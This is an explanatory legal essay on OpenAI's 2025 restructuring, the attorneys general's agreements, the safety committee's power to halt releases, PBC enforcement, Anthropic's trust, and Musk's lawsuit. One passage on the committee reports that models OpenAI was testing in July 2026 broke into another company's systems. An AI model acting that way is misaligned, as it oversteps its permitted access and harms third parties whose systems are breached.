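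The coalition wanted any valuation of the nonprofit's assets to include its right to control the company and to total at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for them in February 2025. It also argued that the nonprofit could not simply switch to other charitable work. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court stopped a corporation that had long run a hospital from spending its assets on medical clinics, reasoning that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use".

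OpenAI had a partial answer in its certificate. The 2020 purpose clause, after the phrase about AGI benefiting all of humanity, allows the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology, along with "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". Grants for teaching people to use AI would fit those words, but general grants to hospitals and schools would not. The passage also supports the argument that safety is part of the purpose, although it permits these activities without requiring them.

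The petition argues that the nonprofit lost real control in November 2023, when staff and investors got Altman's dismissal reversed. If that is right, the public would have lost less from the end of the nonprofit's formal control than the coalition claimed. The proposed remedy would also have produced a rich foundation that did not run the company, much like the December plan, though with a more independent board and probably more money.

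Not for Private Gain took a stricter position in its letter to both attorneys general on April 17. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, because deciding how a leading lab builds and releases its models serves the mission directly and money could not buy the same influence elsewhere. Giving up control would therefore damage the nonprofit's purpose, and under *Oberly* a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose is not binding even if disinterested directors approve it. The letter compares the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other causes.

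The signatories also doubted that the nonprofit would be paid anything for giving up control. OpenAI had described exchanging the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares of similar value, but had not assigned a value to the right to run the company.

The claim that no price could justify giving up control is too strong as a general rule. A director could honestly believe that OpenAI would fall behind without new capital, and that controlling a lab that no longer posed much risk would do little for the mission. Tens of billions of dollars spent on safety research and independent testing might then do more for the mission than control would. If an informed and disinterested board had reached that conclusion, a court might well have deferred to it.

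The December plan was a poor example of such a bargain, though, because OpenAI did not propose to spend the proceeds on making AGI safe. It also had not explained why raising money required ending nonprofit control. The letter pointed out that investors' main stated complaint was about the unfamiliar capped-profit interests, which OpenAI could replace with ordinary shares while leaving the nonprofit in charge.

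### The change of plan in May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation with the same mission, but that the nonprofit would control it and own a large block of its stock. OpenAI would also remove the caps on investors' returns, so the nonprofit would give up its claim to everything above them. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

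SoftBank's finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Garrison Lovely's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). This suggests OpenAI did not need to end nonprofit control to satisfy its largest new investor. It could also mean SoftBank expected the new form of control to make little difference.

Not for Private Gain raised the second worry. A follow-up letter later that month explained that a controlling stockholder chooses directors but does not run the business, whereas the nonprofit had managed the old company itself. The directors the nonprofit chose for the PBC would still have to balance profit against the mission. If the nonprofit fired a director for favoring profit, the replacement would face the same facts and the same duty, and might feel bound to make the same choice.

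The group proposed writing the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It also asked OpenAI either to give the nonprofit's board at least the powers it had under the old operating agreement or to create another independent enforcer. The final terms of October 2025 included the first proposal for decisions on safety and security.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's lawyers answered the foundations' petition on May 15, ten days after the change of plan. Their best point was that the petition opposed a transaction OpenAI no longer intended to carry out. Under the new plan, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to any change of mission or sale of the company. The lawyers concluded that the restructuring was "not a sale or a conversion" and so involved no loss of control to value or prevent.

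That is a good answer to the demand for a valuation and to the argument that control has no price. It also settled whether the nonprofit could fire PBC directors, which press reports had described as undecided. But the lawyers were unfair to call the coalition's account of the plan a misconception, because, as Lovely notes, it was accurate when the coalition wrote it.

They then argued that OpenAI needed to raise more capital. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, while Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. If OpenAI could not keep up, they argued, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI. They added that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure. Lovely thinks this contradicts a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed, but both can be true, since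 a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors turn it down.

The competition argument is reasonable, and the business judgment rule would give the board plenty of room to act on it. But in April, Not for Private Gain had identified a weakness in the argument. Keeping OpenAI ahead serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with its rivals, and the clearest reason to think so was that OpenAI had a legal duty to put humanity first. To the extent that the restructuring weakened that duty, it also weakened this argument for restructuring.

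OpenAI's lawyers responded to the claim that investors were profiting improperly from a charity by comparing OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison shows that a charity may own a business that trades with other companies. It is weaker support for letting outside investors profit, because the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright.

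The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI had told California about the creation of the company in 2019. The foundations said it should have reported the transfer of assets under section 5913. The lawyers replied that OpenAI had reported the change to Bonta's office, but the document they cited is an annual registration report from November 2020, about 20 months later.

The letter is least convincing on the PBC's duties. The lawyers wrote that the PBC would come under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". In the same section they acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, which they presented as a way of making the company accountable to investors. The old operating agreement had put the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The letter therefore established who would choose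 the company's directors, but not whether those directors would have to put the mission first.

### Why the states got their way without suing

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees OpenAI had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice more bluntly attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both accounts are somewhat self-serving, since Jennings had an interest in taking credit and OpenAI still needed the goodwill of both offices. But they agree that the attorneys general influenced the decision. It is unclear from either account whether anyone threatened to sue.

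Other people were pressing OpenAI too. According to a later OpenAI court filing, Musk had failed to get an injunction against an early version of the plan and lacked standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. His own claims were still pending. The foundations and former employees had made the plan publicly embarrassing, but their letters arrived less than a month before the reversal, when Jennings had been reviewing the restructuring for almost seven months. Of the plan's critics, only the attorneys general clearly had the right to ask a court to stop the deal on the public's behalf.

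The funding deadline made that right unusually powerful. According to Lovely, SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead. A lawsuit by either state might have lasted past the end of the year, so OpenAI could have lost the money even if it eventually won. Jennings and Bonta therefore needed only a claim serious enough to worry investors, and they had one under *Oberly* and *Holt*. Not for Private Gain quotes a later statement by Jennings that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

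The states would have much less influence over an ordinary safety decision. OpenAI does not need a letter from an attorney general to release a model, and no investor makes funding conditional on getting one. An attorney general who objected to a release would have to sue and prove a breach, and the business judgment rule would favor the directors. The events of 2025 did not make such a lawsuit easier, because no court ruled on whether giving up control would have violated the special duty in *Oberly*.

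Negotiation also protects only what the officials choose to insist on. Jennings said she aimed to keep the safety mission first, preserve the nonprofit's control, and get the nonprofit fair treatment in money and access to technology. The commitments she announced in October 2025 do not include a cap on investors' profits.

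## October 2025: what the restructuring agreements bind, and how they could be enforced

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of its stock, worth about $130 billion at the time. Bonta had set out California's conditions in a memorandum of understanding the day before, and Jennings set out Delaware's in a Statement of No Objection. Bonta said the concessions ensure that OpenAI will prioritize safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). How far the concessions do so depends on who has to keep each promise and what a court could do about a breach.

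### Who made the promises

The California Attorney General's memorandum is between Bonta, on behalf of the people of California, and the nonprofit. The company, Altman and the directors are not parties. In the memorandum, the nonprofit promises to supervise OpenAI's commercial business. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit as a deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which is part of that business.

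Many clauses describe things that only the company can do, such as publishing an annual report. If the company failed to publish it, Bonta's claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, for not using its control to make the company comply. He would need to rely on another law to sue the company or its executives directly.

The memorandum calls its main clauses "Representations", which normally means statements of fact that the other side relies on, but introduces them with the words "It is therefore agreed". If a representation was false when OpenAI made it, Bonta's decision not to object loses its basis, because clause 22 makes that decision depend on complete information. If OpenAI broke an agreed term later, he could sue for breach of contract. He would probably plead both. Clause 28 also reserves all his other rights, so he can still sue under charity law.

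Clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the nonprofit accepts that court's jurisdiction. The introduction to the memorandum also states that California's charity supervision statute covers out-of-state nonprofits "such as the NFP" (OpenAI's nonprofit). OpenAI's lawyers had declined to argue this point in May 2025, and OpenAI would now find it very hard to claim that California has no authority over a Delaware charity. Clause 5 keeps the directors' duties under Delaware law, so a San Francisco judge would have to apply *Oberly*.

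No clause sets a fine or any automatic consequence for a breach. Bonta would have to ask the court for an order, and only someone who then disobeyed it would risk punishment for contempt. But the memorandum has no end date, and under clause 27 OpenAI cannot terminate it without the attorney general's written consent.

### Class N stock

The nonprofit controls the company through Class N stock. Under clause 2, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors while the nonprofit holds this stock, and the board can also remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the 26 percent stake separately, as ordinary stock that grows in value with the company, so the nonprofit could in principle sell all its ordinary stock and still choose every director.

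Clause 7 protects this control. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or its governance guidelines, to sell itself or its material assets, or to issue more Class N stock. It also needs approval to issue most new stock that could vote in director elections, and to make changes to its certificate or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder. A court could enforce these vetoes fairly easily, because it would only have to check whether the nonprofit had approved the action in writing.

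The weak point is that clause 2 lets the nonprofit's own board give up the stock, and most of the other controls in clauses 2 and 7 last only while the nonprofit holds it. Giving it up would presumably count as a change of control, so Bonta would get 21 days' notice under clause 19. He could not veto the decision, but he could use those days to seek an injunction, arguing, as critics of the December 2024 plan did, that ending the nonprofit's control would violate the special duty in *Oberly*.

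The nonprofit also shares the power to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company's certificate lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Microsoft owned 27 percent after the restructuring (Herszenhorn and Ghaffary, 2025, *Musk's lawyer vows continued legal battle to unwind OpenAI restructuring*). If every share has one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take Microsoft's votes and about 40 of the 47 percentage points that neither Microsoft nor the nonprofit owns.

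That makes it unlikely for now that stockholders will remove a director, and the nonprofit would choose the replacement anyway. But the company can issue ordinary stock without the nonprofit's approval, which would reduce the nonprofit's 26 percent stake and make it easier for other stockholders to reach two-thirds. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use the vote against directors they considered too focused on the mission. Even a small chance of removal might influence a director who wants to keep the seat.

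The power to dismiss the company's chief executive belongs to the company's board, and Class N stock does not give the nonprofit that power directly. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), citing a trial analysis by Musk's expert David Schizer, reports that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to vote for dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This is a secondhand account of an analysis by one side's paid witness, but the threshold is easy to check against the bylaws, and Schizer had little reason to misstate it in court.

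### Safety decisions and the committee

Clause 5 provides that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, the mission and its "public beneficiaries". This mostly repeats what *Oberly* already required. Clause 8 adds a new rule, which the company's certificate must contain. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Because the rule is in the certificate, it binds those directors under corporate law, whether or not the company is a party to the memorandum.

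The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except that they include everything members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. The committee can therefore probably bring a disputed subject under the rule by acting on it. Where the committee has not acted, it is unclear whether the rule applies. For example, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which a company could treat as either a safety matter or an ordinary sale. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

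Clause 8 also mentions the company's board and the committee, but not the company's officers. A chief executive who approves a model with revenue in mind could argue that the rule does not apply to that decision. This argument would probably fail, since officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors and get their authority from the board, but naming officers in the clause would have helped a plaintiff.

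Under clause 9, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Under clause 11, the committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. These provisions could work very differently in practice, because a company that needs the committee's approval cannot release a model until the committee agrees, whereas a company subject only to the committee's power to halt can release the model unless the committee stops it.

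Which of them applies depends on the contract and on a written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board gave the committee its authority. The contract must be consistent with "current practice" before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had published neither document. This matters less to Bonta, whom Clause 9 entitles to a copy of the contract, than to outsiders, who cannot tell whether the company is breaking it without seeing it.

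It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run or a dangerous internal test. The 2024 consent, as clause 9 quotes it, covers "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee can. But clause 11 treats halting a release as the outer limit of the committee's measures, and an executive could argue that stopping development goes beyond that limit. This became a practical question in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

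The nonprofit's board also controls the committee's membership. Clause 11 protects the committee's authority and requires advance notice to Bonta of any material change to that authority, without specifying how many days. But no clause prevents the board from replacing the committee's members. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair only at the time of the restructuring. A later chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but the nonprofit's board could otherwise choose anyone.

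### What the committee is entitled to know

Clause 10 lets the chair of the SSC attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The company must also send the chair everything it regularly sends its own directors, along with any additional information it gives them about safety and security. This partly fixes the 2023 problem, since a director who serves only the nonprofit now has a right to see what the company's board sees. But if executives withhold a test result from the company's board, clause 10 does not entitle the chair to it either.

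Clause 13 could fill this gap. It requires the company to sign a Support and Services Agreement to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. The committee could use this clause to ask for staff of its own or to question a testing team directly, and the company would have little basis for refusing.

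This clause is one of the strongest in the memorandum, provided the nonprofit's directors want to use it. It can be enforced only after they make a request, so a court would have trouble finding a breach if part-time directors never asked for staff. The Support and Services Agreement is also unpublished.

The commitments about meetings, reports and board seats are easier to check:

| Clause | Commitment | How Bonta could show a breach |
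|---|---|---|
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director besides the SSC chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board | The lists of directors |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors will be independent | Difficult, because the company's own board decides who has a compromising interest |
| 17 | The company will publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | No report, or one that does not discuss progress |
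| 18 | Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee will be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter | A refused meeting or late information |
| 19 and 20 | The nonprofit will tell Bonta at least 21 days before it approves a transfer of control, a different mission, a material cut in Class N rights or a move out of California, and will pay for any experts he hires to review the plan | Consent without complete notice |
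| 21 | Directors on both boards will take annual training on their duties to each | Attendance records |

A court could order OpenAI to correct most of these failures, and OpenAI could do so in a few weeks without changing how it builds models. An attorney general might still use a missed deadline as a simple breach to start with and a reason to request documents on more serious matters. Some of the safeguards rely on the company to supervise itself. For instance, its chief compliance officer helps deliver the training that is supposed to keep directors loyal to the mission.

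### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Jennings's Statement contains nearly all of the same terms. Not For Private Gain's comparison matches each important governance clause in California's memorandum to a paragraph in the Statement. The exceptions concern California itself. Delaware did not ask OpenAI to keep its headquarters there, give notice of a move, or acknowledge that it holds charitable assets for Californians.

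Bonta signed a contract with the nonprofit, while Jennings issued a statement that she would not object to the deal, conditional on OpenAI's commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice describes her as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". If OpenAI broke a condition, she could argue that her decision no longer stood and sue under *Oberly* in the Court of Chancery. That argument would be especially useful if OpenAI claimed that she had ratified the restructuring by not objecting.

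Unwinding the restructuring would be extreme, because investors now hold stock they received in it. A judge would more likely order the nonprofit to do what it promised. Delaware is the more natural place to sue over the directors' duties or the company's certificate, since its judges regularly decide such questions. California's contract is more useful for a simple broken promise.

### Who can sue under PBC law

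On matters other than safety and security, the company's directors follow the ordinary balancing rule for PBCs in section 365 of Delaware's corporation law. They satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A plaintiff would find it very hard to prove that a decision to release a profitable model failed this test.

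Since section 365 gives directors no duty to the public, only stockholders can sue them over how they balance stockholders' interests with the public's. OpenAI's rival Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explanation of its own structure, that the PBC form lets directors consider the public without making them directly accountable to it. Someone harmed by an unsafe model might sue the company for the injury, but could not sue to enforce the mission.

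Under section 367, stockholders who want to enforce the balancing requirement must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If 26 percent of OpenAI was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth about $500 billion, and 2 percent was worth about $10 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft each own more than enough. Employees who cared about the mission would have to pool very large holdings to reach 2 percent.

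The threshold would fall sharply if OpenAI sold shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. In a listed company, plaintiffs need only 2 percent of the stock or $2 million of it, whichever is less. A small fund could then buy enough shares to sue. But it could argue that the directors had given the mission too much weight as easily as too little, and an investor who wanted a higher share price would have more reason to argue that they had given it too much.

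The rule that safety decisions may consider only the mission could support a claim that the directors considered money when the certificate forbade it, rather than a claim that they balanced competing interests wrongly. A stockholder with less than 2 percent of the shares could argue that section 367 does not apply to such a claim. This argument is untested, and the plaintiff would still have to follow the usual rules for derivative suits, which normally leave the decision to sue with the company's board.

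### When the chief executive ignores a halt

Suppose that on a Friday the SSC orders the company not to release a model due out on Monday, and the chief executive tells staff to release it anyway. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses the risks, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The chief executive might therefore claim authority under company policy to release the model. Clause 11 addresses that claim by allowing the committee to halt a model even if the company's own thresholds would permit its release.

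The nonprofit could sue the company under the SSC contract and ask for an emergency order against the release. This would be a much easier case than one about fiduciary duty, because the judge would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous or whether the chief executive had acted in good faith. The nonprofit would need to show that the contract gave the committee the power to stop this release, that the committee had used that power, and that money could not repair the harm. The company could not rely on the business judgment rule, which does not excuse a breach of contract.

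The company's best defense would be to argue that the dispute was not really about safety and security, or that the committee had not followed the contract's procedure. The contract could also require another step, such as mediation, before a lawsuit. If the company released the model on Monday before a judge could act, the court could still order the company to switch it off, provided the company was running it on its own computers. The court could not recall the model if the company had published its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

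The committee might be able to authorize this lawsuit itself if the 2024 consent gives it that power. Otherwise the decision belongs to the nonprofit's full board, most of whose members also sit on the board of the company they would be suing. The nonprofit's board would need lawyers who did not work for the company, and Not For Private Gain was still asking in 2026 whether that board had its own counsel.

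The nonprofit could act faster by replacing the company's directors. It does not need a court's permission to do so, and clause 19 does not require it to notify Bonta. At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit had nine directors, and all except Kolter also made up the company's board. Altman was the only employee among those eight. If the reported bylaw is in force, five of the other seven would have had to agree to dismiss him.

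Suppose Kolter and four other directors want to dismiss the chief executive. They are a majority of the nonprofit's nine directors, but Kolter has no vote on the company's board, where the other four are one short of the five votes they need. They can use the Class N stock to remove one of the three nonemployee directors who disagree. The four would then be two-thirds of the remaining six, which is enough. The supermajority rule would therefore slow a determined majority of the nonprofit's board but not stop it.

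If only four of the nine directors wanted to act, they could not use the Class N stock, because they would not have a majority of the nonprofit's board. The supermajority rule matters more when the board is hesitant, because needing an extra vote gives the chief executive more time to persuade people. Even a successful dismissal could be reversed, as in November 2023, if the staff threatened to leave. But the directors could now point to a written order that the chief executive had disobeyed, which would be much easier to explain to employees than a lack of candor.

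If the nonprofit's board instead does nothing, Bonta could sue the nonprofit in San Francisco, arguing that it had promised a committee with authority to halt releases and then let the company treat that authority as optional. He could ask the judge to make the nonprofit enforce its contract with the company. Jennings could bring a similar case in Delaware and add that the directors had abandoned the mission. Either official would have an unusually good case, because the nonprofit's own safety committee had already decided that the release was too dangerous.

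The attorneys general might also have to bring the company and its executives into court, but the memorandum gives them no direct claim against either. California sued both the nonprofit and the company in November 2026, but relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

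### When the committee stays silent

Now suppose testers warn the SSC that the same model can break into well-defended networks. The committee discusses the warning for an hour and decides not to intervene. The company releases the model, and the decision turns out to be badly wrong.

The nonprofit has no contract claim, because the company has not disobeyed anyone, unless the contract requires the committee's active approval and the committee never gave it. Even then, only the nonprofit could normally enforce the contract, and its board is unlikely to sue over a release that its own committee allowed. The board could replace the company's directors, but most of them also sit on the nonprofit's board. Other stockholders have invested in the model's success. The attorneys general are the only plaintiffs with both a clear right to sue and a reason to do it.

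Anyone challenging the committee's decision in this example would face the business judgment rule, because the committee received the warning, discussed it and made a decision. Its members could explain that the safeguards seemed adequate, or that delay would have let a less careful competitor get ahead. The committee's error would not by itself prove a breach.

Clause 8 gives the attorneys general a possible way around this presumption. If the minutes record that a member wanted to avoid delaying revenue or upsetting investors, the committee considered something that the certificate excludes. A judge could then find a breach without deciding how dangerous the model was. But under ordinary PBC law, directors are supposed to consider stockholders' interests, so the same minutes would help the defense.

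Careful directors would seldom leave such a record. They could describe almost any commercial reason as serving the mission, since OpenAI has long argued that it must stay at the front of the field to influence how AGI turns out. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require the committee to give written reasons at the time of each important decision. The memorandum does not require this, but it gives Bonta regular meetings with a different committee of the nonprofit's board, and he can also use his statutory power to demand documents.

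The attorneys general could instead try to show a conflict of interest. OpenAI had named four members of the committee, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, and all of them except Kolter were also company directors. A seat on both boards would probably not be enough alone, because the attorneys general accepted that arrangement. They would need to show that a member had a more personal interest, such as a business that depended on early access to the model.

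The nonprofit's finances could also make the committee less cautious. The nonprofit holds a warrant, a right to more shares, that OpenAI describes as worth "significant additional equity" if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this favors speed over caution. But the money would go to the charity, not to the directors personally, so a court would be unlikely to treat the warrant as a conflict of interest that defeats the business judgment rule.

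If the committee had received the warning and never discussed it, the attorneys general would have a stronger case, because they could argue that its members knew they had a duty to act and consciously ignored it. Even so, the most likely remedy would be a fresh review by the committee or a change in its membership, months after the release.

### Whether the agreements made enforcement easier

The attorneys general gained most where OpenAI made specific promises. Before October 2025, they would have had to prove that directors had breached a broad duty to the mission. Now they can also sue over a missing report, an ignored order or a contract the company never signed. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, acknowledges that oversight may increase in practice, because the attorneys general now have regular meetings and previously had only the power to investigate. The San Francisco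 court clause and the 21-day notice also make a quick lawsuit more realistic.

The agreements also preserved more of a role for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, which would have made it mainly a grantmaker. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that they offer stronger protection than earlier proposals of that kind. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, though he wanted to see who would serve on it and how they were connected to OpenAI.

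The result is weaker than the structure in place from 2019 to 2025. The old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, and the nonprofit managed the company. Now the mission comes first only in safety and security, and the nonprofit acts mostly by choosing the company's directors. Because the nonprofit has less power, charity law covers less of what the company does. An attorney general who thought OpenAI was neglecting the mission in its pricing or lobbying would now have to explain why the nonprofit should have replaced directors who were allowed to balance the mission against profit.

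The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit could once have decided not to commercialize AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it, which they no longer do. The company must publish the Charter, a requirement that a lawyer in Jennings's office called one of "the key concessions", but the company's certificate doesn't include the Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. Bonta could complain if the company took the Charter down, but would have difficulty forcing it to help a rival.

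The overlap between the boards weakens nearly every new power. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The nonprofit's directors may have to sue a company they also direct, or vote to remove themselves from its board. Not For Private Gain adds that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock would mostly protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Musk.

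Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, thought the attorneys general had given away too much. He told Herszenhorn and Ghaffary that a hasty deal could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct." Clause 23 left Musk's lawsuit untouched. But an attorney general who accepted the new structure would now find it awkward to argue in court that it is unlawful, so the most promising cases are those in which OpenAI fails to follow it.

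On balance, the agreements made it easier to enforce a safety decision once the nonprofit has made it, but did much less to ensure that the nonprofit makes one. That still depends on nine people, most of whom also run the company.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC, but no charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds its Class T stock and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reported when the company went public in November 2026. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the vote for the other three directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and the published terms do not give them a power like the SSC's to halt a model. They can request information, though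 the company may refuse for reasons such as customer confidentiality. They must use their powers to balance profit with the mission, whereas OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety decisions.

The people who can enforce the purpose of Anthropic's trust are mainly inside the business. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company can sue to enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Because it is a trust for a purpose and not a charity, the attorneys general do not have the supervisory role that they have at OpenAI, and no public official would have a charity-law claim against the trustees if they failed to act. Anthropic's trustees are,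 however, more clearly separate from the company's board than most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors are. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026.

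## 2024 to 2026: Musk's lawsuit and the limits of private enforcement

While the attorneys general were negotiating with OpenAI, Elon Musk was trying to enforce its founding purpose in court. Few private plaintiffs will be better placed than he was to bring such a case. Musk had co-chaired the nonprofit with Altman, given it tens of millions of dollars and sat on its board until February 2018, and he could pay for years of litigation.

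### From state court to federal court

Musk first sued in February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco. His main claim was that Altman had violated the nonprofit's charitable purposes. He withdrew that suit and in August 2024 filed a broader one in the federal court in Oakland, where Judge Gonzalez Rogers took the case. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025), he also alleged racketeering and violations of federal antitrust and securities laws. By November the complaint contained 26 claims, and Musk had added Microsoft as a defendant and brought in two more plaintiffs, Shivon Zilis and xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

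Bringing xAI into the lawsuit made it easier for OpenAI to present the whole case as one competitor's attack on another, because the antitrust claims were about harm to a competitor.

Musk then asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a plaintiff until trial. Among other things, he wanted to stop OpenAI from turning the nonprofit into a for-profit business or transferring its important assets. At the hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given so much money without a written contract. His lawyer said Musk and Altman's relationship had been "built on trust". The judge replied, according to Fortune (2025), that it was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake".

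Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on March 4. A plaintiff normally has to show a likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, a balance of hardships in the plaintiff's favor and a benefit to the public. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which was not enough. But she wrote that if there was a trust, the other factors would favor him, because the public suffers irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a business. She offered a fast trial on the trust claim alone.

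Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School took the order to mean that there might well be a trust and "a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Garrison Lovely's *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* goes further and argues that the judge would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing. This slightly misdescribes the ruling, since she accepted his standing for the motion and doubted whether the trust existed. Still, OpenAI now knew that the judge took the objection to a conversion seriously. Two months later, it abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control, though the attorneys general probably influenced that decision more.

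### Whether the gifts created a trust

People often give money to charities without creating a trust. In California, a charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a settlor (the person who sets up the trust) who shows an intention to create it. The settlor does not have to use the word "trust". Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes.

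A charity may spend an ordinary gift on any of its purposes. But if Musk's money was given in trust, OpenAI had to keep to the trust's terms even if its board honestly believed other terms would serve the mission better.

Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. No gift document recorded them, so he relied mainly on emails. In June 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman answered the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

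OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had made an ordinary gift to support OpenAI's existing mission. They also pointed out that he himself had considered a for-profit OpenAI and had proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, as "its cash cow".

The 2017 exchange is the clearest sign of a condition on Musk's donations, but it came late. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which Gonzalez Rogers issued in January 2026, Musk gave about $38 million, including $12.7 million in office rent from 2016 to 2020 and quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. After he left the board in February 2018, he paid a little under $10 million more, all for rent. A court that found a condition only in the 2017 emails might have applied it to perhaps a quarter of the money.

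Sources differ on the total. The 2025 injunction order put it at more than $44 million, and Fortune put it at around $45 million. The lower figure comes from the later order, issued after the two sides had exchanged evidence, and coverage of the trial also used it.

OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial only when the important facts are not in real dispute. It argued that a donor's terms cannot create a separate trust if they match what the charity already does. Gonzalez Rogers found no authority for that argument. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital does that research anyway. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached his terms.

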